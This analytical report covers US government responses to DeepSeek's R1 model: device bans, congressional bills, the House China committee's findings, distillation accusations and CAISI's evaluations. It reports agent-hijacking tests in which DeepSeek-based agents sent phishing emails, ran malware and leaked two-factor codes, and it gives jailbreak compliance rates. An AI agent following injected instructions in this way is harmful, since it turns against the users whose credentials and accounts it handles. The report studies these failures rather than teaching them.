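Wiz had tested a server, Feroot a web page and NowSecure a phone app, but none of them had examined R1's weights. Fixing every fault they found would not have changed R1's answers, and an American company could have offered R1 through a well-built app without any of those faults.

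### One prompt sent three ways

Suppose an official in a state transport department pastes three sealed bids for a bridge contract into R1 and asks for a comparison. The risks depend heavily on where that copy of R1 is running.

If the official uses DeepSeek's own app, DeepSeek stores the bids on servers in China. It may also have the official's email address, phone number and date of birth from the account, as well as the phone's model and the official's typing rhythm. Chinese intelligence officers could demand all of this data, and a criminal could steal it if DeepSeek left another database open. An eavesdropper on the network might learn which phone the official uses, but probably not the contents of the bids.

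If the official instead uses R1 on the servers of an American company such as Microsoft, DeepSeek receives no data, so Beijing has no Chinese company to ask for the bids. The official still has to trust Microsoft. Depending on the contract, its staff might be able to read the prompt. A hacker might also break into its systems, or an American court could order it to hand over records. These are the risks of using any American chatbot, and governments already accept them for email.

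On the third route, the department downloads R1 and runs it on a computer with no internet connection, so the bids never leave the building. The full model needs a powerful server, so a small office might choose one of the distilled versions, two of which DeepSeek built on Llama models from Meta, an American company. The remaining privacy risk is that someone who can get at the computer, including a colleague, could read the bids. The department must also check that its copy of the model is genuine, since the House had warned that criminals were using DeepSeek to spread malicious software.

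Some risks remain on all three routes because they come from the model's weights. R1 might misread a figure and recommend the wrong bid. Its trained safeguards are weak wherever it runs. If one bidder were a Chinese state company, the official might reasonably wonder whether R1 would favor it. NowSecure warned that censorship built into the model would persist in copies hosted elsewhere unless someone altered the model. Researchers have since tested that claim.

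Officials wrote most of the device bans with DeepSeek's own app in mind. The Texas order forbids employees to download or use the listed apps, but an official who uses R1 through Microsoft is using neither DeepSeek's app nor its website, and an offline copy is hard to describe as an app. Australia's broader wording includes DeepSeek's products, so it could extend to a downloaded model. Italy's order concerned the companies that processed Italians' data, and they process none when somebody runs R1 offline.

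The gap makes sense if the purpose of a ban is to keep data out of China. NowSecure recommended self-hosting or using Microsoft's version instead of the app, and a department that did either would have removed most of the danger that Texas described. The gap makes less sense for New York, which had also cited censorship, because banning DeepSeek's app does nothing about censorship in the copy that Microsoft hosts.

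By 2026, Chinese open-weight models were also reaching users through American products. That April, two House committees began investigating this, sending letters to companies including Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' chairmen published their findings in November in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). An employee who had deleted DeepSeek's app could still be sending work to a Chinese model without knowing it. If the American company ran the model on American servers, the employee's data would be about as safe as on the second route, and the 2025 app bans would not have applied.

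### Two bills in Congress

Members of Congress wanted a rule for the whole executive branch. On February 7, 2025, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, the Republican Darin LaHood and 16 other representatives from both parties introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). The Democrat Jacky Rosen and the Republicans Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version on February 27. GZERO Media compared the House bill to the law banning TikTok on federal devices, which Biden signed in December 2022.

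The House bill would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove any "covered application" from their information technology. The bill defines that term as "the DeepSeek application" or any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or a company High-Flyer owns. Agencies could keep the app for law enforcement, national security work and security research if they recorded how they would limit the risks.

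The definition clearly covers DeepSeek's app but does not mention models or weights. It probably does not cover R1 on Microsoft's servers, because Microsoft provides that service. It is unclear whether it covers a downloaded copy. A lawyer could argue that the copy is software developed by DeepSeek, but the bill seems to have been written with phones in mind.

The second bill, the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), is about national origin in general. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it on June 25, and John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi, LaHood and Ritchie Torres introduced a House version the same day. It followed the House China committee's recommendation in April that the government stop buying any AI model from China, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI*. The law firm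 Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists the bill's foreign adversaries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Under the Senate text, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials who assess suppliers, would list AI that a foreign adversary had "produced or developed" and update the list at least every 180 days. An owner could get a product removed by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it and persuading the council that this was true. Listing would depend on a model's origin rather than its capabilities, and the bill offers no way to get a model removed through testing. A Chinese model would stay on the list even if it resisted every jailbreak and answered every question about Tiananmen Square, and an American model would not be eligible for listing even if it were dangerous.

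The bill also covers companies outside the four countries. It counts a company as a foreign adversary entity if people or firms based in those countries own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly. A French start-up could qualify if Chinese investors held a fifth of its shares, even if its engineers had never worked with anyone in China.

Press accounts tended to call the bill a ban, and the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) summarises it as prohibiting the purchase and use of such AI. The Senate text is milder, requiring agency heads to "review and consider" listed products for exclusion and removal, using procurement powers that Congress created in 2018. An agency that reviewed a product and decided to keep it might well have complied. Agency heads could also approve exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism, counterintelligence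 or work critical to their agency's mission.

The wording is also unclear about the second and third routes. The duty to consider removal applies to AI "provided by" a covered foreign adversary entity. R1 could be on the list because a Chinese company developed it, but an agency using Microsoft's copy could argue that an American company had provided it. R1's place on the list is also open to dispute, because the list covers AI developed by a "foreign adversary", which the bill defines as a country. The wider definition, which includes private companies, belongs to a separate term. The sponsors surely meant to include DeepSeek, whose case had prompted the bill, but a court might have wanted explicit wording.

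Neither bill has become law. In mid-2026 the trackers PolicySoup and wtfvote.us listed both versions of the DeepSeek bill as still in the committees that first received them, and on August 3 Steptoe listed the No Adversarial AI Act only as introduced. The bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Federal restrictions on DeepSeek came instead from a law passed in December 2025 and an October 2026 Department of Homeland Security order that also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek.

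## The House China committee's report and the charge of copying US models

The House Select Committee on the CCP, often called the House China committee, published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on April 16, 2025, twelve weeks after R1 came out. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released the report together. They called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and made four findings: DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, changes its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, probably copied American models, and appears to run on restricted American chips.

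The committee began with DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state. Corporate records show that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company and also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that gave DeepSeek $420 million. The company's connections to the state are weaker. It operates in a subsidised technology district in Hangzhou whose official plan invokes "Xi Jinping Thought", and Liang studied under a researcher whose work has military uses. Much the same could be true of many Chinese start-ups. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), the press release for the report, attributed the district's ideology to the company itself.

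### User data and China Mobile

The best evidence for the first finding was DeepSeek's own disclosure that it stored users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. The committee went further and wrote that DeepSeek funnels the data through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a "Chinese military company" under a formal US Defense Department designation. The evidence for this was the code that Feroot had found on DeepSeek's web login page.

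An outside expert had seen no data going to China Mobile, and the committee conceded in the body of its report that the extent of any transmission "remains unconfirmed", but left this out of the summary. A few lines after that concession, it wrote that DeepSeek's reliance on China Mobile "ensures" that networks under Chinese government control store and carry Americans' data. A link on a login page can't support this claim about where DeepSeek stores its users' conversations.

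The committee also cited tracking tools from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, and NowSecure's discovery that the iPhone app sent some data unencrypted. All of this concerns DeepSeek's hosted service, so the finding does not apply to a downloaded copy of R1.

### Where the 85% figure came from

According to the committee's second finding, DeepSeek "covertly manipulates" its answers to match CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The claim about the law is well founded, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to reflect "core socialist values". The committee also wrote that the chatbot reportedly alters or suppresses 85% of its responses on politically sensitive topics.

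The committee's endnote for that number cites a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Promptfoo's co-founder, Ian Webster, set out to measure how often R1 refused questions that the CCP would probably want censored. He started with questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, then used a model to generate more, for a total of 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic.

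Webster noticed that R1 skipped its usual written reasoning when it gave a stock patriotic reply, so he counted an answer as censored if the marker that closes the reasoning was missing. When asked how to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. He counted the answers to 1,156 of the 1,360 prompts, or 85%, as censored.

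Webster picked the questions because he expected R1 to refuse them, so the 85% refusal rate mostly measures how well he predicted Chinese censorship. He thought R1 had answered the other 15% because they were not specific enough to China. Stricter selection might have brought the rate close to 100%, while a random sample of what people ask chatbots would have produced a far lower one. If one question in 200 touched a subject like those in Webster's set, and R1 refused 85% of them, it would refuse about four questions in every thousand for political reasons.

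The test also counted only refusals, so it could not detect an answer that R1 had reasoned through and then slanted. Such an answer would fit the word "covertly" much better than a patriotic speech does. Webster thought DeepSeek had done the minimum needed to satisfy the authorities, and he found that R1 could give a full answer when a question was set in another country. Ars Technica's reporters tried some of the same prompts in an article reposted as Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*. R1 gave them detailed answers to some questions it had refused in Webster's test, so the refusal rate probably varies between runs. Webster had not yet put comparable questions to American models, so the 85% has no baseline.

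The committee's report limits the 85% figure to sensitive topics. Its press release dropped that limit and added "more than", referring to "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses". The Taipei Times (2025) wrote of "up to 85 percent of responses". A headline in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, *US House Committee finds 85% of DeepSeek AI chatbot replies filtered*, applied the figure to the chatbot's replies in general. Taiwan News reported that DeepSeek suppressed more than 85% of "Taiwan-related content", although Taiwan was only part of a set covering nearly 70 topics. A reader of most of these accounts could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek censors responses on everyday subjects, such as recipes and homework, at the same rate.

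The general finding holds despite these problems. R1 does refuse to answer or recite official positions on subjects that matter to Beijing, and DeepSeek's own filter rules, published later that year, require answers to comply with local laws. But the committee concluded much more broadly that people "must" assume DeepSeek's outputs serve Beijing's strategic interests unless they can see how much control the state exercises. This rule puts the burden of proof on the maker, as the Commerce Department had done with Kaspersky, and a good test result alone would not meet it.

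### The first distillation charge

The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models, based on what American companies had told it. Unnamed industry leaders expressed "high confidence" that the copying had happened. OpenAI wrote in a letter that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning from its models despite its guardrails, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and rework training data. It added that R1's reasoning and phrasing sometimes resembled those of its own models. The committee quoted one paragraph of the letter and kept the rest on file, so outsiders could not examine the account records behind OpenAI's claims.

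OpenAI was in a good position to know, since it can see how customers use its service, but it also had an obvious interest in presenting a cheap competitor as a copy. The resemblance in phrasing is the weakest part of its case, because the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote and any model trained on the web will absorb some of it. DeepSeek's researchers made this point when referees reviewed their paper for Nature. Scientific American reported that they denied R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had taken in AI-written text from the internet. Their denial does not address the charge about grading and filtering.

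Copying could explain at most part of R1's success, since the experimental R1-Zero had improved without worked solutions from another model. R1 also learned from written examples, and a stronger model's answers would have been useful as examples.

The committee's summary called the copying "unlawful". The only rule it cited was OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using OpenAI's output to build competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, and an American start-up that did the same would also be in breach. The committee later used firmer wording without new public proof. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Moolenaar said the 2025 report had shown that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property from frontier U.S. AI firms".

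### Restricted chips

The committee's fourth finding relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. These were 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee wrote that tens of thousands of them were "currently restricted" from export to China, which does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek obtained them illegally.

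The H20s were half the total. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with American rules, but the committee's recommendations still treated it as a chip to restrict, as the Trump administration had just done. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the new limits would cost Nvidia up to $5.5 billion in writedowns that quarter. DeepSeek could have bought H800s lawfully until October 2023, and High-Flyer could have bought A100s before the first controls in 2022. But Nvidia could not legally sell the 10,000 H100s to China without a licence. If the estimate is right, somebody may have smuggled them, or DeepSeek may have rented them in another country. The committee asked for controls on remote use of American chips, which would block such rentals.

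The committee also pointed to Singapore, whose share of Nvidia's revenue had grown as China's fell, although shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. That pattern could be a sign of smuggling, but it would also appear if multinational companies paid through Singapore offices for chips they used elsewhere. The committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports to DeepSeek. According to the Reuters headline in the committee's endnote, however, the charge was fraud, and the link to Nvidia's chips came from the media.

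Nvidia replied that it followed "to the letter" the government's instructions on what it could sell and where, according to Tech Policy Press. The committee didn't really dispute this about the chips Nvidia had designed for China. It objected to selling China the best chips the rules allowed.

Moolenaar's 2026 letter drew on documents the committee had since obtained from Nvidia. They showed that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and they gave the same number of H800 chip-hours for V3 that DeepSeek had published in 2024. Nvidia may have repeated DeepSeek's figure, but nothing in the passages Moolenaar quoted suggests that V3's main training run needed smuggled chips. He acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary customer.

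His new complaint was that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation planners had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download those models, so military use alone doesn't show that DeepSeek works for the military. That use does support his narrower argument that an American chip company cannot promise that its sales to China will never help the military.

### What the committee recommended

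The committee grouped its recommendations under two headings, one on export controls and Chinese models and the other on "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. It wanted the government to:

- give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, more money for analysis and enforcement
- keep the existing chip controls, extend them to chips such as the H20, and work with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment
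- control remote access to data centres and models that depend on American chips
- define models that matter to national security by their capabilities as well as by computing power
- protect and reward whistleblowers who report export violations
- consider making chip companies track their customers, require restricted chips to verify their location, and examine exports to places such as Singapore more closely
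- write security standards that help AI developers resist distillation and theft
- ban federal agencies from buying AI models of Chinese origin or using them on government devices
- monitor China's progress towards highly advanced AI, include AI in military exercises, prepare contingency plans and give national security more weight in export decisions.

Most of these proposals aim to slow China down. Only the procurement ban would directly change which models American officials use. It goes well beyond the evidence on user data because it would apply to any Chinese model, including an offline copy of R1. Of the four findings, only the one about censorship describes a fault that such a copy would still have. In his 2026 letter, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to start writing rules on American industry's use of Chinese models as well.

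The committee's report mentions dangerous capabilities only in its recommendations. The committee gave "capable of assisting in the creation of weapons" as an example of how officials might define an important model, and it wanted agencies to evaluate frontier models for safety and security. None of its findings covers whether R1 could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and the report does not discuss misalignment.

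The committee had evidence on safeguards available in Cisco's January jailbreak test, but cited the test only to support the claim that user data goes to China and never mentioned its result. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned the US government about DeepSeek in March 2025, The Decoder reported. OpenAI stressed that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to do harm, and called the company "state-controlled". Anthropic was worried that R1 would give information about biological weapons even to users who stated a harmful purpose. The committee's report is much closer to OpenAI's warning.

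### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI repeated its charge in a memo to the committee on February 12, 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been investigating the matter with Microsoft since soon after R1's release, and it conceded that its defences had not stopped the practice. In the memo, OpenAI also raised DeepSeek's censorship of subjects such as Taiwan. Moolenaar responded that the CCP's playbook was to "steal, copy, and kill". DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately reply to Bloomberg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

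Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000, or about 1%, although it was the best known of the three and news reports usually named it first.

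Even 150,000 good exchanges could make a difference to a later model, since DeepSeek had begun R1's final training recipe with only a few thousand written examples. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses against set criteria. The grading matches what OpenAI had described a year earlier. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also asked for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thought these would help DeepSeek train its own models to change the subject, which would mean that an American model had helped a Chinese company censor its product.

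The two companies' accounts support each other to some extent. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek traffic to particular researchers, but it published totals and descriptions without the underlying records. It also used the episode to defend export controls, which it had long favoured, arguing that Chinese progress looked more home-grown than it was. It accepted that distillation is a normal technique, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but objected to its use without permission. Fortune (2026) described the boundary between wrongdoing and standard industry practice as disputed.

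The White House took up the charge on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He named no companies, Defense One (2026) reported. The White House promised in the memorandum to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, but The Next Web pointed out that it imposed no sanctions. The memorandum was issued weeks before Trump was due to visit Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

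China's embassy in Washington called the allegation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. TechRadar, which reported that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, also quoted an earlier embassy statement that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Neither embassy statement addresses the specific figures. In May, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an article from Fudan University in China, argued that Americans were treating a widely accepted technique as theft and a security threat.

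The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who had carried out campaigns to copy US models. It would also create a public list of offenders and allow the president to freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for strong sanctions but concedes that the public record did not show how much any Chinese laboratory depended on distillation. Nearly everything then known had come from the companies that said they were victims.

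On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targeted models included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Late 2024 is early enough for the extraction to have contributed to R1.

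The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had used to produce training data for R1 and another model. One was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so the list must include work done after the original R1. Moonshot allegedly used 18 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

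The advisory is stronger evidence than the company statements because three government agencies signed it, and they do not sell models. The word "core" is harder to assess. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and billions of tokens divided among six companies would be a tiny fraction of that. But examples used late in training have an effect on a model far out of proportion to their number. Settling the question would require knowing how well these models would have performed without the American data.

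The agencies described a much more limited role for Beijing than Moolenaar had in 2025, when he called DeepSeek a weapon in the party's arsenal. According to CyberScoop, they found that political leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was likely aware of what the companies were doing. CyberScoop also noted that the American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on protected work without permission.

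### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

The distillation charge is mostly about property and competition. It becomes a safety argument when accusers add that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI made this claim about biology and chemistry in its February memo. Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that releasing their weights would spread the danger beyond any government's control.

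It is plausible that training on another model's answers would copy its abilities without its safeguards. A developer who wants a better coding model collects another model's answers to coding problems and trains on them. Those answers contain few refusals, because models seldom refuse ordinary coding requests, and the developer can remove any that do appear. The new model therefore gets a lot of practice at coding but almost none at refusing. Some American safeguards are also outside the model, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests and staff who close abusive accounts, so training on the model's answers cannot copy them.

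A developer can add its own safeguards after distilling a model. American companies do this when they distil their own models, and DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training. R1 still failed badly against jailbreaks, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly in Cisco's test, and nobody had accused Meta of copying it from a Chinese or American competitor. A model can evidently have weak safeguards without illicit distillation, and DeepSeek's brief safety training may be enough to explain why R1's were weak.

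There is also little public evidence that the copying transferred dangerous knowledge. Anthropic listed the abilities the three companies had sought from Claude, chiefly reasoning, coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. Better coding could help an attacker break into computers. Biology and chemistry were not on the list, and Claude should have refused the most dangerous questions on those subjects. However, Helen Toner (2026), a researcher on AI policy, told the Senate that American companies' efforts to prevent misuse had had "mixed success". A model that reasons better may be more useful to a would-be poisoner even if nobody taught it about poisons, but that would be true however it had learned to reason.

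To test the claim directly, researchers could train two copies of one base model, one on Claude's answers and the other on data from elsewhere, and give both the same safety training. They could then compare how often each model helped with harmful requests and how useful that help was. Anthropic reported no such experiment, and its post supports the claim only with argument.

The White House took a broader view of what copying removes. In his memorandum, Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers strip out security protocols and the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A model that recites Beijing's position on Taiwan and one that explains how to culture a pathogen would both count as having lost their guardrails. The maker's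 government has a lot to do with the fault in the Taiwan case, but the pathogen case has much more to do with how much effort the maker put into safety.

In written answers to a House committee, published by U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic said that most American models have guardrails, while Chinese models like DeepSeek's "often lack basic safeguards". That may well be right as a rough generalisation about 2025, and a buyer with no time for testing could use it. Testing would show a buyer that R1 lacks these safeguards, even if the buyer didn't know who made it, and that Llama lacks them too.

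## US government evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025

The House China committee had relied on corporate records, statements by American companies and tests run by others. The US government had its own test results from September 2025, when CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, published the first of five evaluations of Chinese models in ten months. The early evaluations tested for both danger and ideology, but the later ones mostly left ideology out.

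### CAISI's mandate

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and much of its new work concerned other countries. CAISI lists its tasks as assessing the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that might come with an adversary's AI. It is also the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and research.

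In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, directing CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, including their agreement with CCP talking points. Biden's 2023 order had defined dangerous models by their capabilities, regardless of who made them. Under the new plan, CAISI chose models for study based on where their developers were located, then tested them. The tests could still come out in a model's favour, a chance the Commerce Department did not give Kaspersky.

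### The first evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss had open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

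CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to a copy that a hospital might download, but not to DeepSeek's app, which has an extra filter.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, but the margin varied widely by subject. CAISI republished many of the scores in a December report. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 89%. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks in that report and trailed it only on the two hacking benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, V3.1 scored 54.8% and gpt-oss 42.6%.

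CAISI found that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but CAISI counted what it cost to complete a task, including retries. A 35% saving means that V3.1 cost about 54% more than GPT-5 mini (for example, $1.00 for a job that costs $0.65 with GPT-5 mini), not 35% more as MeriTalk (2025) reported.

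CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That growth started from a low base because R1 was released that month, and other measures of popularity conflict. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in its first four weeks. That was about 25% more than gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, received in its first month. But the download figures in CAISI's December report imply that people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the month after each came out.

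### Hijacking and jailbreaks

DeepSeek's models did much worse on security. CAISI defines agent hijacking as putting malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may read, so that the agent takes harmful actions its user did not ask for. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

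The rates matter as well as the ratio, since a ratio of 12 can describe a common failure or a rare one. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. In another set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model produced none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. An agent with failure rates like these is not safe to use for reading email from strangers while it has access to passwords.

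When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI again used DeepSeek's most secure model, so its choice of model did not exaggerate the gap.

Anthropic had reported similar weaknesses in its written answers to the US Congress, which published them. It said it had tested R1-0528 on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. The model refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, about half. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that DeepSeek's R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks.

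### How the CCP narrative test worked

CAISI made its own test for agreement with CCP narratives because no standard one existed, Tom's Hardware reported. The test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. CAISI looked for CCP talking points in the answers and described those it counted against DeepSeek as inaccurate and misleading.

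CAISI defines the resulting score as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. For example, if CAISI lists four talking points for a question about Taiwan and a model's answer agrees with one of them, the answer scores 25%. If the model's next answer agrees with none, its average over the two questions is 12.5%. A score of 12% could come from a few answers that agree with most of the talking points or from many answers that agree with a few, so it does not mean that 12% of the model's answers are propaganda.

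The headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models. The rates Ticong reported were fairly low. V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, so its rate was about twice theirs in English and four to six times theirs in Chinese.

These figures are far below the 85% that the House committee had quoted, but they don't contradict it, because Webster counted refusals while CAISI counted how many specific claims an answer supported. CAISI also calls its score a measure of censorship, which is slightly imprecise, because a model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings withholds information but might not repeat any talking point.

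The American models also scored above zero. The models may have made mistakes, or some talking points may have been close enough to defensible opinion that a model with no censorship training would occasionally agree with them. Judging whether a claim about Chinese history is misleading takes more discretion than checking a mathematics answer, and the judge here works for a government that opposes China on many of the subjects.

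Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored models, raised the related objection in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had not tested American models for bias towards the United States. He is right that a fair comparison of political slant would need such a test. DeepSeek still warrants closer scrutiny because American law has no equivalent of China's political rules for AI-generated content. CAISI's test gave evidence that V3.1's weights encoded official Chinese positions, but it could not show how DeepSeek's political slant compared with that of other models.

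### What "adversary AI" added

In a statement included in CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the findings as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI had tested only one foreign company, DeepSeek, so its results don't cover models from other foreign countries such as France or Canada. American models did not all dominate either, since V3.1 was ahead of gpt-oss on most of the published capability scores. CAISI worded its own announcement more cautiously, stating that DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

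Lutnick also treated DeepSeek's weakness and its danger as parts of one argument. But a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to a criminal, so lower capability reduces that danger. The hijacking results do show a danger, mainly to people who build agents on DeepSeek's models. None of the tests measured whether DeepSeek was an adversary, and China's legal status as a foreign adversary would have been the same if R1-0528 had resisted every attack.

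Hartford went further and called the evaluation a "political hit piece". He stressed that it had found no backdoors, spyware or data theft in the weights, and accused CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's hosted service and a downloaded copy. He was right about the lack of evidence for backdoors. But his second complaint is a weak defense of DeepSeek, because CAISI tested downloaded weights, and an agent built on them can give away its user's passwords without sending anything to China.

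Politicians immediately used the findings. Darin LaHood, a sponsor of the House bill to remove DeepSeek from government devices, told Axios he hoped the evaluation would win the bill more support from both parties. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". The findings didn't fit LaHood's bill well, because the faults CAISI measured are in the model's weights. Microsoft's copy would have them too, and the bill probably doesn't cover that copy.

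### Whether nationality explains the security results

American models can be hijacked too. CAISI attacked an OpenAI agent by combining hijacking with ordinary software flaws, and the attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI, which worked with CAISI on the problem. CAISI also analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and reported that participants succeeded at least once against every model. The models differ in how often attacks succeed, and DeepSeek's did badly on that measure.

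Attributing this to DeepSeek's nationality would require ruling out at least two other explanations. Open-weight models may generally have weaker protection, or DeepSeek in particular may have put less effort into safety.

The obvious control for openness is gpt-oss, an American model whose weights are also public. CAISI's announcement said that R1-0528 complied with 94% of requests when a common jailbreak was used, but for the American "reference" models it gave only an average, 8%. If gpt-oss was one of four models in that average, it complied with at most 32% of requests, even if the other three complied with none. That would be far below R1-0528's rate, and it would mean that a company can publish a model's weights and still train it to resist a common jailbreak. Hartford called gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he gave no figures and may have had other techniques in mind.

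CAISI's hijacking test compared DeepSeek, which is open-weight, with American "frontier" models, which may all have been closed. If so, the test cannot show how much of the 12-fold gap is due to openness and how much to national origin.

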